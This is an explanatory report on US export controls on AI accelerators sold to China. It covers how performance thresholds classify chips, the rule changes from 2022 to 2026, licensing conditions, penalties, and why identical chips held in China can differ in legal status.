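# AI chip export controls and stockpiles of mixed legality: how enforcement works when banned and permitted chips sit side by side

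## The basic rules on exporting AI chips

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. The United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022 and has changed which chips are banned several times since. One Chinese data center may therefore hold a stock of mixed legality, with some chips bought before a ban, some shipped from the US under license, and some smuggled in. An inspector cannot tell these apart by sight, because an A100, an older Nvidia chip, that reached China in early 2022, before the restrictions, is the same product as one smuggled in during 2025.

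A chip's legal status depends on when it crossed the border and on whose authority, and a product name in a contract does not establish either. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a study by C4ADS, a US nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, covers contracts from July 2025 to January 2026. In one, a state-owned telecommunications institute bought four A100s. In a tender, Shanghai Maritime University asked for ten gaming cards and two A800s, a version that Nvidia once sold lawfully in China.

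### Why governments control chips

Chips are one of the few things a government can restrict to slow a rival's progress in AI. Research papers and model files cross borders in seconds, but chips are physical goods with serial numbers, so officials can count them. Only a few companies make the best ones. Nvidia and AMD design most of those sold on the open market, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them. According to C4ADS, US technology also underpins the design of the most advanced chips worldwide, which gives Washington leverage over who gets them.

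The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on civilian technology with military uses, uses this leverage. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the official reasons, which are that models trained on advanced chips can help a state design and use weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China seeks such models to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

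Critics doubted from the start that the number of makers would stay small. A member of Congress relayed a company's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would fill the gap left by US suppliers. BIS answered that it shared the concern about unilateral US controls and meant to keep them as focused as possible.

The advantage also shrinks as chips move further from the factory. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how Nvidia sells to some customers directly, while others buy from server builders such as Dell and Super Micro or through distributors. There are only a few large distributors, but they sit above a network of small resellers scattered across many countries, and chips become hard to count at that level.

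### What the regulations cover

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The EAR apply to sending an item out of the United States (an export), sending it from one foreign country to another (a reexport), and passing it to a new user or a new use within a foreign country (an in-country transfer). For example, shipping a server from California to Singapore is an export. The buyer in Singapore would make a reexport by shipping it on to Shanghai, or an in-country transfer by handing it to another firm in Singapore.

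ECRA lets BIS change these rules without advance notice or public comment, which helps explain how the line could move so often. For example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect the day it was published. Companies have asked for more warning. BIS replied in its 2023 rule that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

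### Classifying a chip

An exporter starts by finding the item's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) on the control list. ECCN 3A090 covers advanced chips, and ECCN 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), which BIS defines as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and AI models consist largely of such steps. The formula has a 2 in it because manufacturers' datasheets count each step as two operations. An exporter can therefore apply the formula by multiplying the advertised number of operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length.

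The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP, which is speed multiplied by bit length, is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. With 16-bit numbers the chip runs at half the speed, so its TPP is the same. When bit lengths give different results, BIS uses the highest result. Nvidia also advertises twice this speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but BIS counts only the ordinary "dense" speed.

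A TPP of 4,800 or more is enough by itself to bring a data-center chip under 3A090. The H100 has more than three times that. The A100, with 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, comes to 4,992 and so lies just above the line. BIS added a test for smaller chips, since a buyer could otherwise assemble the same computing power from many parts that each stay below 4,800. This test uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic circuits in square millimeters. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 falls into the same top tier, 3A090.a. A lower tier, 3A090.b, takes in two groups of chips:

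- those with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

3A090 does not cover chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centers. This exempts most gaming cards, but not Nvidia's RTX 4090, the card in the Shanghai tender, which has a TPP of about 5,300.

TPP measures only arithmetic performance. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory, which makes it better at many AI tasks, so a rule based on TPP alone would treat the two chips the same. TPP is still useful because officials can add it up across all the chips in a building. A November 2026 rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies applies above a total of 12,000,000 TPP, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is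 the computing power of about 758 H100s.

### Checking the destination, the buyer and the use

After classifying the chip, the exporter checks its destination. For AI chips the most important list is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China, which under US export rules includes Hong Kong, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats Macau the same way. Exporters need a license for these destinations and for many countries in two other groups of concern, D:1 and D:4. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026, extends the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS considers these five to have a higher than normal risk of diversion, the movement of goods from their declared buyer, place or use to a forbidden one. In those five countries, companies with a US headquarters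 or a US parent are exempt if the exporter files reports.

A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau needs a license wherever it takes delivery, so the requirement covers a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) traces this requirement to November 2023, and BIS restated it in guidance of May 31, 2026. BIS also restricts exports to foreign companies and persons on its Entity List, a list of those it regards as a threat to US security or foreign policy. In September 2025 it extended those restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies, then suspended the change. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to January 10, 2027. Until then, a subsidiary that is not itself listed can avoid a restriction that applies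 to its parent.

Finally, use for military purposes or in certain supercomputers can trigger a license requirement, even when the item and destination would not otherwise require one.

### How BIS decides on a license

If any of these checks shows that a license is required, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults other government departments. They may grant the license, attach conditions to it, refuse it or return the application without a decision. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 gives a total of about 30,500 applications for goods of every kind in calendar year 2025, and an average processing time of 62 days.

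BIS announces in advance how it will review license applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials expect to refuse an application, and the applicant has to give them a reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts, with no default answer. Neither policy is a ban or a permission in itself, but the difference in practice is large. Until January 2026, a presumption of denial covered nearly all advanced chips for China.

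The January rule opened case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, a range that includes the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security attached a long list of conditions. The applicant must certify, among other things, that:

- US customers will not wait longer for their own orders, and the chips will not take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them
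- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will stay at or below half of what US customers have received
- the recipient will carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks, that is, inquiries into who its own customers are, to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips over a network
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test samples from every shipment before it leaves.

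The applicant must also list remote users with ties to China or any of seven other places, including Russia and Iran. The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau, so whether a chip qualifies can depend on its route as well as its processing power.

| Transaction | Starting point of the review |
|---|---|
| H200 from the United States to a user in China, with all certifications | Case-by-case |
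| H200 from a third country to China (reexport) | Presumption of denial |
| H200 from one user to another within China (in-country transfer) | Presumption of denial |
| H200 from the United States to a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia | Presumption of denial |
| Chip above either limit, from the United States to China | Presumption of denial |

A Chinese company thus has a better chance of getting a license for H200s in Shanghai than for the same chips in its own building abroad. House of Representatives records show approvals under the new policy for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", so they show that the exports were permitted but give little indication of how many chips arrived.

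### Why US rules reach foreign chips and foreign resellers

Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, and many pass through companies that have no office in the United States. US law claims authority over them on several grounds. An item of US origin stays under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) wherever it goes. A foreign-made product falls under them if controlled US parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25 percent. *Penalties Issued for Export Violations*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes a case involving the 25 percent threshold, in which a company paid $1 million after it valued the US parts wrongly and concluded that its exports from abroad were exempt.

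The foreign direct product rule matters more for AI chips. It applies the EAR to a foreign-made chip, even one with no US parts, if the maker used certain US technology or software or produced the chip in a plant that depends on US equipment. Advanced chip factories rely on US tools, so few advanced chips fall outside the rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that foreign factories therefore need a BIS license to deliver chips to certain Chinese design firms on the Entity List, even if the chips never enter the United States.

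US export law also applies to resellers abroad. A trader in Singapore who sends H100s to China without a license breaks US law just as a trader in Texas would. Avellar and Grunewald quote the US government's phrase for this, "The law follows the goods." Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does later unless they had "knowledge" that it meant to divert the chips. BIS reads "knowledge" broadly, so warning signs in a transaction create a duty to ask questions, and a seller may not protect itself by avoiding the answers. General Prohibition Ten separately bars people from dealing in, using or servicing an item they know was involved in a violation.

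It is easier for US officials to establish legal authority over a chip than to find out what happened to it. To trace a chip through a foreign reseller, they need access to the company's records and perhaps its premises. Avellar and Grunewald judge that this may be impractical without formal cooperation from the foreign government.

### Penalties

The Justice Department brings criminal cases, and BIS, acting for the Secretary of Commerce, brings civil ones. Under the U.S. Code, a criminal conviction requires that the person willfully committed a violation, or willfully attempted, conspired in or helped with one. The maximum penalty for each violation is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the defendant is abroad, prosecutors also need an arrest and usually an extradition.

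The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose civil penalties on its own authority, including on foreign companies, without proving that the violation was willful. The maximum is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to the BIS *Penalties* page. For AI chips, twice the transaction value is nearly always greater. The 56 chips that C4ADS found in Chinese contracts cost about $30,000 each on average, and at that price twice the value of a sale exceeds the fixed sum once the sale includes seven chips.

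BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which bars it from any transaction subject to the EAR and bars others from taking part in one with it. To stop an imminent or ongoing violation, BIS can issue a temporary denial order for up to 180 days without hearing from the company first. For a company that depends on US technology, losing export privileges may do more harm than a fine.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reports that its investigations led to 65 criminal convictions in fiscal year 2025 and that it completed 53 civil actions worth $108 million. These totals are a poor guide to how chip controls are enforced, because the convictions include gunrunning to Mexico and drug offenses. Cadence Design Systems received the largest civil penalty that year, $95 million, for exporting chip-design software and hardware to Chinese parties on the Entity List. According to the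 Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*, the official in charge of export enforcement said the maximum fines are too low to deter bad actors and offered to work with Congress on stronger ones. The law on military exports allows fines of up to $1.2 million per violation.

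## How changing rules left layers of lawful and banned chips

US officials tightened the limits on AI chip exports to China in October 2022, October 2023 and April 2025, then loosened them in the summer of 2025 and again in January 2026. Each tightening stopped new shipments of the chips it banned but left those already in China in place. Nvidia responded to the first two by designing chips that fell just under the new limits, so Chinese companies kept buying lawfully and added a different product to their stock in each period.

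### October 2022: a limit on the links between chips

The first restriction came in a letter to Nvidia, which disclosed at the end of August 2022 that the government now required a license to send the A100 or the forthcoming H100 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a general rule on October 7, and the rule's new entry for AI chips, 3A090, took effect on October 21. The entry applied only to China, and nearly all license applications faced a presumption of denial. BIS asked the public whether a broader or different control was warranted.

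In 2022 a chip fell under 3A090 only if it met two conditions. Its speed multiplied by the bit length had to reach 4,800, the figure BIS later used for TPP. It also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions (ArentFox, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022). The second condition matters because companies train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly pass partial results to one another, and slow links leave the processors idle.

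The A100 has links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, and the H100 has links of 900. To get below the export threshold, Nvidia had to reduce either arithmetic speed or link speed, and it chose link speed. In November 2022 it introduced the A800, an A100 with links of 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, an H100 with slower links, followed in March 2023. The new chips were as fast as the originals at the 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic that AI models mostly use, so their total processing performance (TPP) is the same.

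Chinese companies could buy both without a license, and they used them well. An April 2025 critique of the controls by IFP, a Washington think tank, found that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its V3 and R1 models, which surprised many US policymakers, largely on Nvidia chips. The vast majority of these were H800s and H20s, a later model, which Nvidia had sold freely. The chips' slower links made training less convenient but did not prevent it.

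### October 2023: arithmetic and density instead of links

BIS announced a new test on October 17, 2023, because chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training, according to the trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily. The new test dropped the link-speed condition and relied on TPP and performance density, with the thresholds given in the previous section. The A800, with a TPP of 4,992, now exceeded the threshold of 4,800, and the H800, at about 15,800, far exceeded it. The RTX 4090 gaming card, which had escaped the 2022 rule because its links are slow, also exceeded the threshold.

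Giving exporters notice of a new rule also gives buyers time to place orders, a difficulty that recurs in every later episode. In public comments on the 2022 rule, one company wrote that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it, and others asked for more time to prepare. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) disputed the first point but simplified the calculations, and it delayed most of the new rule by 30 days, to November 17. The government ended the delay early for Nvidia with another letter, which applied the requirement to its data-center chips from October 23. By then the A800 had been on sale for about eleven months and the H800 for about seven.

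The 2023 rule also extended the license requirement beyond China to other countries of concern, such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. In the first year of the controls, a dealer in one of those countries could receive H100s without a license, although sending them on to China was already illegal.

Nvidia responded to the new test with the H20, which went on sale in China in early 2024. The chip performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368. The main part of the lower control tier, 3A090.b, starts at a TPP of 2,400. The tier also covers weaker chips if their density is at least 3.2. The H20 has an area of about 814 square millimeters, so its density is 2,368 divided by 814, or about 2.9. Because the H20 falls just below both thresholds, Nvidia could sell it to most Chinese customers without a license.

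The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's power by the measure BIS used, but it is better for some work because Nvidia gave it faster memory. To produce each new word of an answer, a language model has to read its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, from memory. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes, the H20, which reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, can read them about 57 times a second. The H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second and can read them about 48 times. The H20 is therefore about 19 percent faster in this example, which is consistent with IFP's figure of 20 percent for inference, the running of a finished model. The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because it can use each reading of the weights for all of them, and arithmetic speed becomes the limit.

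When BIS wrote the 2023 thresholds, inference seemed less important than training. It became more important with models that reason at length before they answer. Developers also began to use inference during training, to generate practice material and to let a model learn from its own attempts. IFP argued that people working in AI could see this change almost a year before its critique appeared, while the rules still measured only arithmetic.

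### April 2025: the H20 stopped by letter, then licensed

By early 2025 the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion. The chip was below every performance threshold, so critics who wanted to stop the sale turned to the supercomputer rule, which forbids sending even less powerful chips to China without a license if the exporter knows they will go into a computer above a certain size.

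IFP calculated that a data center reaches this size with about 2,700 H20s. To stay within the rule, the three buyers would have had to spread their order over nearly 500 sites, which makes little sense when AI companies gain so much from putting their chips in one place. IFP also cited Tencent's reports, which suggest that the company had trained a large model on H20s. IFP estimated that a lawful cluster would have needed at least four months to train it. This evidence is circumstantial, since Tencent has not disclosed how long the training took, and IFP accepted that lawful use was possible in theory.

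The government reached a similar view. Shortly after IFP's critique appeared, Nvidia disclosed that officials had told it the H20 needed a license because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS can do this with an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that a certain export requires a license. The method is fast and gives buyers no warning, but the letter binds only the company that receives it and doesn't change the public control list. A reseller who looked up the H20 in May 2025 would have found it below the same thresholds as in March.

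The stop lasted about three months. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the administration assured Nvidia in July 2025 that it could resume shipments. BIS began to issue licenses in August, and Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. The H20s now in China may have arrived before April 2025, when no license was necessary, or under a license after the summer. If Nvidia shipped any in between without a license, it would have broken the rules, although the chip was the same throughout.

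### January 2026: licenses for the H200

In early December 2025 President Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy the H200 and similar chips if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, a tariff and the BIS rule of January 15, 2026, put this into effect. The rule sets limits of 21,000 for TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second for memory bandwidth.

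The limits are just above the strongest chip that BIS named as an example, AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000. The H200, with about 15,800 and 4,800, is further below the limits. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, exceeds both. The A100 and the H100 are below them, so an exporter that meets the other conditions can now apply to sell China these chips, which the first rule kept out.

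#### A limit on special designs and on volume

BIS offered the easier review only for chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that this excludes chips designed solely for export, and so prevents a repeat of the A800, the H800 and the H20. The applicant must also report the chip's specifications and explain any change to them since launch.

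The volume cap has a similar effect. It limits exports of a model to China to half of what US customers have received. If they have received a million H200s, exporters can send China up to 500,000. A model made only for China has no US sales, so its cap is zero. BIS describes the cap as a limit on shipments in the introduction to the rule, but the binding text defines it by total TPP.

The count of US sales runs from the product's first commercial shipment to the date of the application. For the H200, which reached customers in 2024, the count already covered well over a year of sales when the rule took effect. The cap is therefore loosest for chips that have sold well for a long time, and it rises with every further US sale.

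#### Proof that US customers do not lose out

The promise not to delay US orders covers all of the applicant's advanced chips, so Nvidia is not allowed to fill a Chinese order for H200s if that would make a US customer wait longer for a B200. Morgan Lewis expects BIS to examine claims about factory capacity closely, so it advises exporters to keep production forecasts and records of factory use.

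The condition on factory capacity is hard to reconcile with how Nvidia described its business in 2025. IFP noted that year that Nvidia had several willing buyers for each chip it could make, and that its chief executive had called manufacturing capacity the real constraint. If that is still true, almost any order from China takes up capacity that could serve another customer. An exporter can answer that the older H200 does not compete with newer chips for the same production lines, or that the other customers are outside the United States. Officials can use the condition to refuse nearly any application, so its effect depends largely on how strictly they read it.

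#### Testing and access

The laboratory that tests each shipment must confirm the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed, using samples it chooses itself. It must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the deal beyond its fee. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time, and an exporter that relied on that laboratory loses the easier review until it finds another. The tests guard against a seller shipping a stronger chip than the license allows, but they cannot show where a chip goes after it arrives.

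The conditions on the buyer address that risk, at least on paper. Besides the buyer's KYC checks, the applicant must describe the physical security at the Chinese site and confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use and that no military user or company on the Entity List will access them remotely. A buyer that rents out computing power needs BIS's approval to share the weights of models trained on the chips with anyone not named in the application.

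The Bureau of Industry and Security plans to check the certifications routinely, by whatever means it considers appropriate, but most of the facts about the buyer come from the buyer. Morgan Lewis warns that recent enforcement cases show a customer's assurance is not enough when other information suggests it is false.

#### The tariff

On January 14, 2026, the day before the rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on imported chips in the same performance range. It exempts chips for US data centers, research, startups, government bodies and some other uses. The tariff mainly affects chips that enter the United States and are then re-exported.

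The export rule ensures that chips for China pass through the United States. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, but the laboratory test has to take place on US soil, and only exports from the United States qualify for case-by-case review. The importer pays the tariff when the chips arrive, the laboratory tests them, and the exporter then sends them to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so an import tariff is a legally safer way to collect the money than an export charge.

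#### What has happened since

BIS estimated that the new policy would bring about 100 more license applications a year. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But few approved chips had shipped by July 14, 2026, when Kessler told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). His remarks covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

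By August 2026 China was also licensing imports case by case, and that month it approved the first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. A lawful H200 in China may therefore need permission from both the US and Chinese governments.

The US terms for the H200 appear to be unchanged. The rule of November 19, 2026 deals chiefly with rented computing and risky destinations, and the four main changes that Morrison Foerster lists do not include any to the January conditions. One of the four removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule but left it in the regulations for another eighteen months, so exporters had to work with a published text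 that the government had told them to disregard. Morrison Foerster notes that this left doubt about parts of the rule that only restated older guidance.

### Which chips had a lawful route to China

The table shows how the changing rules affected the main chips. Its third column shows when a company could sell each chip to ordinary commercial customers in China and whether it needed a license.

| Chip | TPP | Lawful sales window to China | Status in December 2026 |
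|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2020 to August 2022, no license needed | License required; case-by-case review if the exporter meets the January 2026 conditions |
| H100 | about 15,800 | None before 2026 | Same as the A100 |
| A800 | 4,992 | November 2022 to October 2023, no license needed | License required; presumption of denial unless US sales support an application |
| H800 | about 15,800 | March to October 2023, no license needed | Same as the A800 |
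| H20 | 2,368 | Early 2024 to April 2025, no license needed; from summer 2025 with a license | License required under the 2025 letter, although the chip is below the 3A090 thresholds |
| H200 | about 15,800 | Only with a license, since January 2026 | Case-by-case review |
| MI325X | about 20,900 | Only with a license, since January 2026 | Case-by-case review |
| B200 | about 36,000 | None | Presumption of denial |

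Chips with a higher TPP do not always face stricter rules. The H200 has more than six times the TPP of the H20 and three times that of the A800, yet it has the clearest path to a license. Any Chinese company could order the A800 in the summer of 2023, but it is now harder to export lawfully than the H200.

### The dispute over where to draw the line

Critics of the rules say that the government acts too slowly and that Chinese companies use the delay to stockpile. Their strongest evidence is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor in an AI chip. News of planned controls leaked nearly six months before BIS imposed them in December 2024. In that time, IFP reports, the Chinese chip maker Huawei bought enough of this memory to cover about a year's needs. BIS used the same reasoning to defend the abrupt start of its 2022 rule, saying that a delay would have allowed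 stockpiling.

The H800 involved a different kind of delay. Nvidia designed it for Chinese companies and could sell it for seven months before officials responded, so buyers did not have to anticipate a ban. The H20 remained on sale for more than a year. Nvidia designed both chips to fit within the published thresholds. IFP also lists Huawei's purchase of more than two million chip dies (the bare pieces of silicon from which finished processors are made), but this is weaker evidence for the critics' point. Huawei obtained the dies from TSMC through shell companies, in breach of rules already in force. Updating the rules faster would not have stopped the purchase, but better checks on TSMC's customers might have.

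Nvidia draws the opposite lesson. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, called the export controls a failure in May 2025. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in about four years, and that the controls had given Chinese competitors the motivation and government support to develop faster. (*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Huang has since left the post.) Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a related argument when he defended the return of the H20 in July 2025, suggesting that China's developers will stay dependent on American technology if China can buy chips that are good but not the best.

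A loss of market share would not by itself support Huang's claim, because a ban on Nvidia's best products would lower its share even if Chinese companies made no technical progress. The claim needs evidence that Chinese firms now produce better chips, or more of them, than they would have without the controls. In April 2025 IFP saw little sign of this. It estimated that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 910C, had about 60 percent of the H100's inference performance, and that Huawei had parts for only about a million of them. Many of those parts were the TSMC dies and the stockpiled memory, so the 910C depended partly on foreign factories.

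Under US regulations, a control is ineffective if China can get a comparable item from a non-US source "in sufficient quantities". IFP concluded that Huawei's chips did not meet the quantity test because Chinese AI companies would want far more than Huawei could make. That judgment is more than a year and a half old. By August 2026, James was describing a Chinese market led by domestic chips, and concluded that the H200 had come too late for Nvidia.

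Nvidia's supporters can see this outcome as confirmation that years of restrictions created a rival that a late policy change could not undo. Their opponents can point out that Washington approved H200 sales in large numbers and Beijing held them back, which suggests that China wanted independence from US chips whatever the US rules allowed. The slow arrival of the H200 counts against Lutnick's argument in particular, because a government that restricts imports can keep its developers from becoming dependent on US chips. It has less bearing on Huang's, since China might not have adopted such a policy, or been able to sustain it, if the controls had never threatened its supply.

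The evidence for stockpiling is firmer because it rests on dated events: an announcement or a leak, a wave of orders, and then a ban. It shows that advance notice and easily met thresholds weaken a control. Critics sometimes draw broader conclusions from it, but it doesn't show whether a strict and sudden control would slow Chinese chip making or speed it up.

The two sides disagree less about how to design thresholds than their rhetoric suggests. In 2025, IFP recommended that BIS add memory bandwidth to its measures because TPP and density did not capture the H20's main strength. It also wanted a technical team in government to predict which properties would matter next. The January 2026 rule uses memory bandwidth only to decide which controlled chips can get an easier review. It does not control chips because of their bandwidth, so it left the H20 outside 3A090.

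## Why two identical chips can differ in legal status

US export law applies to transactions, so a chip's legal status depends on what people did with it, which inspecting the chip doesn't reveal. The serial number identifies the chip, but an investigator still has to find out who sold it, who received it and whether anyone had a license.

BIS's *Part 736*, which contains the ten general prohibitions of the EAR, lets people trade in an item without a license unless the regulations require one. Whether they do depends on the item's classification, its destination, its end user, its end use, and supporting conduct such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project. Only the classification depends on the chip itself, and BIS can change it, as it did for the A800 in October 2023. Exporters have to follow the rules in force on the day of the transaction, so the date matters too.

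### Four H200s

Four identical H200s can have quite different legal positions, as in this example.

| Where the chip is | How it got there | License |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | A US exporter ships it to a Chinese company in 2026 | Required, and the exporter has one |
| Shenzhen | A reseller in Singapore sends it to a Chinese buyer in 2024 | Required, but nobody applied |
| Johor, Malaysia | A server dealer delivers it to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary in August 2025 | Required, but the dealer believes otherwise |
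| Singapore | A local cloud company buys it in August 2025 and rents it to a customer in Beijing | Required on paper for the purchase, under a rule that BIS has promised not to enforce |

The Shanghai chip is lawful because of its license, and the license's conditions still apply after delivery. General Prohibition Nine forbids anyone to break them. Under BIS's *Part 764*, which covers violations and penalties, the exporter's certification that no banned user will get access to the chip also stays in effect. An exporter who learns a year later that the buyer is renting the chip to a company on the Entity List must therefore tell BIS in writing immediately. The exporter could be liable for making a false statement or failing to notify BIS, and the buyer for breaking a condition or reselling the chip without a license. It is less clear how BIS would learn of a breach, since the buyer does the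 screening.

The Shenzhen chip is legally the simplest case. Sending it from Singapore to China was a reexport that needed a license, and in 2024 BIS would almost certainly have refused one. The reseller is liable, and anyone who ordered the shipment or helped with it may be too. The open questions are factual, such as whether the reseller's supplier knew where the chip was going.

The Johor chip's legal status depends on who owns the buyer, because companies with a Chinese parent need a license even in Malaysia. BIS first wrote this requirement as an end-user control, and General Prohibition Five applies to those who "knowingly" breach such controls. In January 2025 BIS moved the requirement for the strongest chips, including the H200, to another part of the regulations, where the prohibitions do not mention knowledge. A dealer who never asked about the buyer's parent therefore probably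 had a weaker defense in August 2025 than a year earlier.

The subsidiary could also be liable if it kept using the chip while knowing that the sale was illegal. How BIS will treat such buyers is unsettled. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) allows "bona fide operators" of data centers to keep using and servicing their chips until further notice, but *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) points out that the guidance does not define the term.

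The purchase of the Singapore chip needed a license only under the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had announced it would not enforce. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that this announcement was a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt expect the decision to have little practical effect, but it leaves a technical doubt about the legality of such purchases.

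The rental is a separate matter because it moved no hardware across a border. As late as April 2026, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) described rentals to Chinese customers as generally permitted, subject to end-use restrictions and sanctions screening. Under the November 2026 rule, a supplier needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 758 H200s. The status of the Singapore chip can therefore depend on how many others the operator rents out. The rule also covers later changes of use, which could make the operator liable as well as the supplier. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule contains "contestable" assertions by BIS about whether earlier rentals were legal.

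### General Prohibition Ten

Most export rules concern the person who sends an item. General Prohibition Ten concerns everyone who deals with the item afterwards. It applies when a violation has occurred in connection with an item, or is about to occur, and a person who knows this does any of the following:

- orders, buys, sells, lends or finances the item
- exports, reexports, transfers, transports, forwards or removes it
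- uses, stores, conceals or disposes of it
- services it in some other way.

BIS repeats the ban in Part 764 and also prohibits negotiating to bring about any of these acts. The ban applies to people outside the United States too, and no license exception overrides it.

Suppose the Shenzhen chip's first owner sells it in 2025 to a cloud company, which borrows money for the purchase and installs the chip in another firm's data center. A year later the chip's memory fails, and the cloud company sends it to a repair shop. The cloud company, the lender, the data center operator and the repair shop took no part in the smuggling, but under General Prohibition Ten each commits its own violation if it knows how the chip reached China.

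If the cloud company bought the chip in good faith, the purchase did not breach General Prohibition Ten. But once the company learns that the chip was smuggled, it may not use or sell it, or even store it or throw it away. The text sets no date after which this restriction lapses. Two people can therefore have different legal obligations for the same chip at the same time, because only one of them knows its history.

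BIS gives the owner two options. The owner can report the violation and ask for permission to keep using, selling or servicing the chip, or it can send the chip back to the United States, which requires only a notice to the head of BIS's enforcement office. A returned chip needs no special permission afterwards, although the ordinary export rules still apply to it. Neither option is attractive to a company in Shenzhen, which would have to identify itself to a foreign enforcement agency and might lose the chip. They are more useful to a data center in Singapore or Malaysia that wants to keep buying from US suppliers.

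### What counts as knowledge

BIS can fine a company that violates export rules through an honest mistake. General Prohibition Ten is narrower because it requires knowledge, which BIS defines to include "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer this awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or willfully avoided learning the facts.

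According to a post on NYU's compliance and enforcement blog, this test has been in the EAR since 1996 and in the US law against foreign bribery since 1988. In bribery cases, it covers companies that pay officials through agents and take care not to ask where the money goes. Companies that sell chips through a chain of resellers may be similarly tempted not to ask where the chips go.

In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard to its definition of "knowledge", which would have made it easier to hold careless traders responsible for what a sensible trader would have understood. The current definition has no such standard, so an enforcer has to show what the trader was aware of or chose not to find out, and carelessness alone may not be enough.

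#### Red flags

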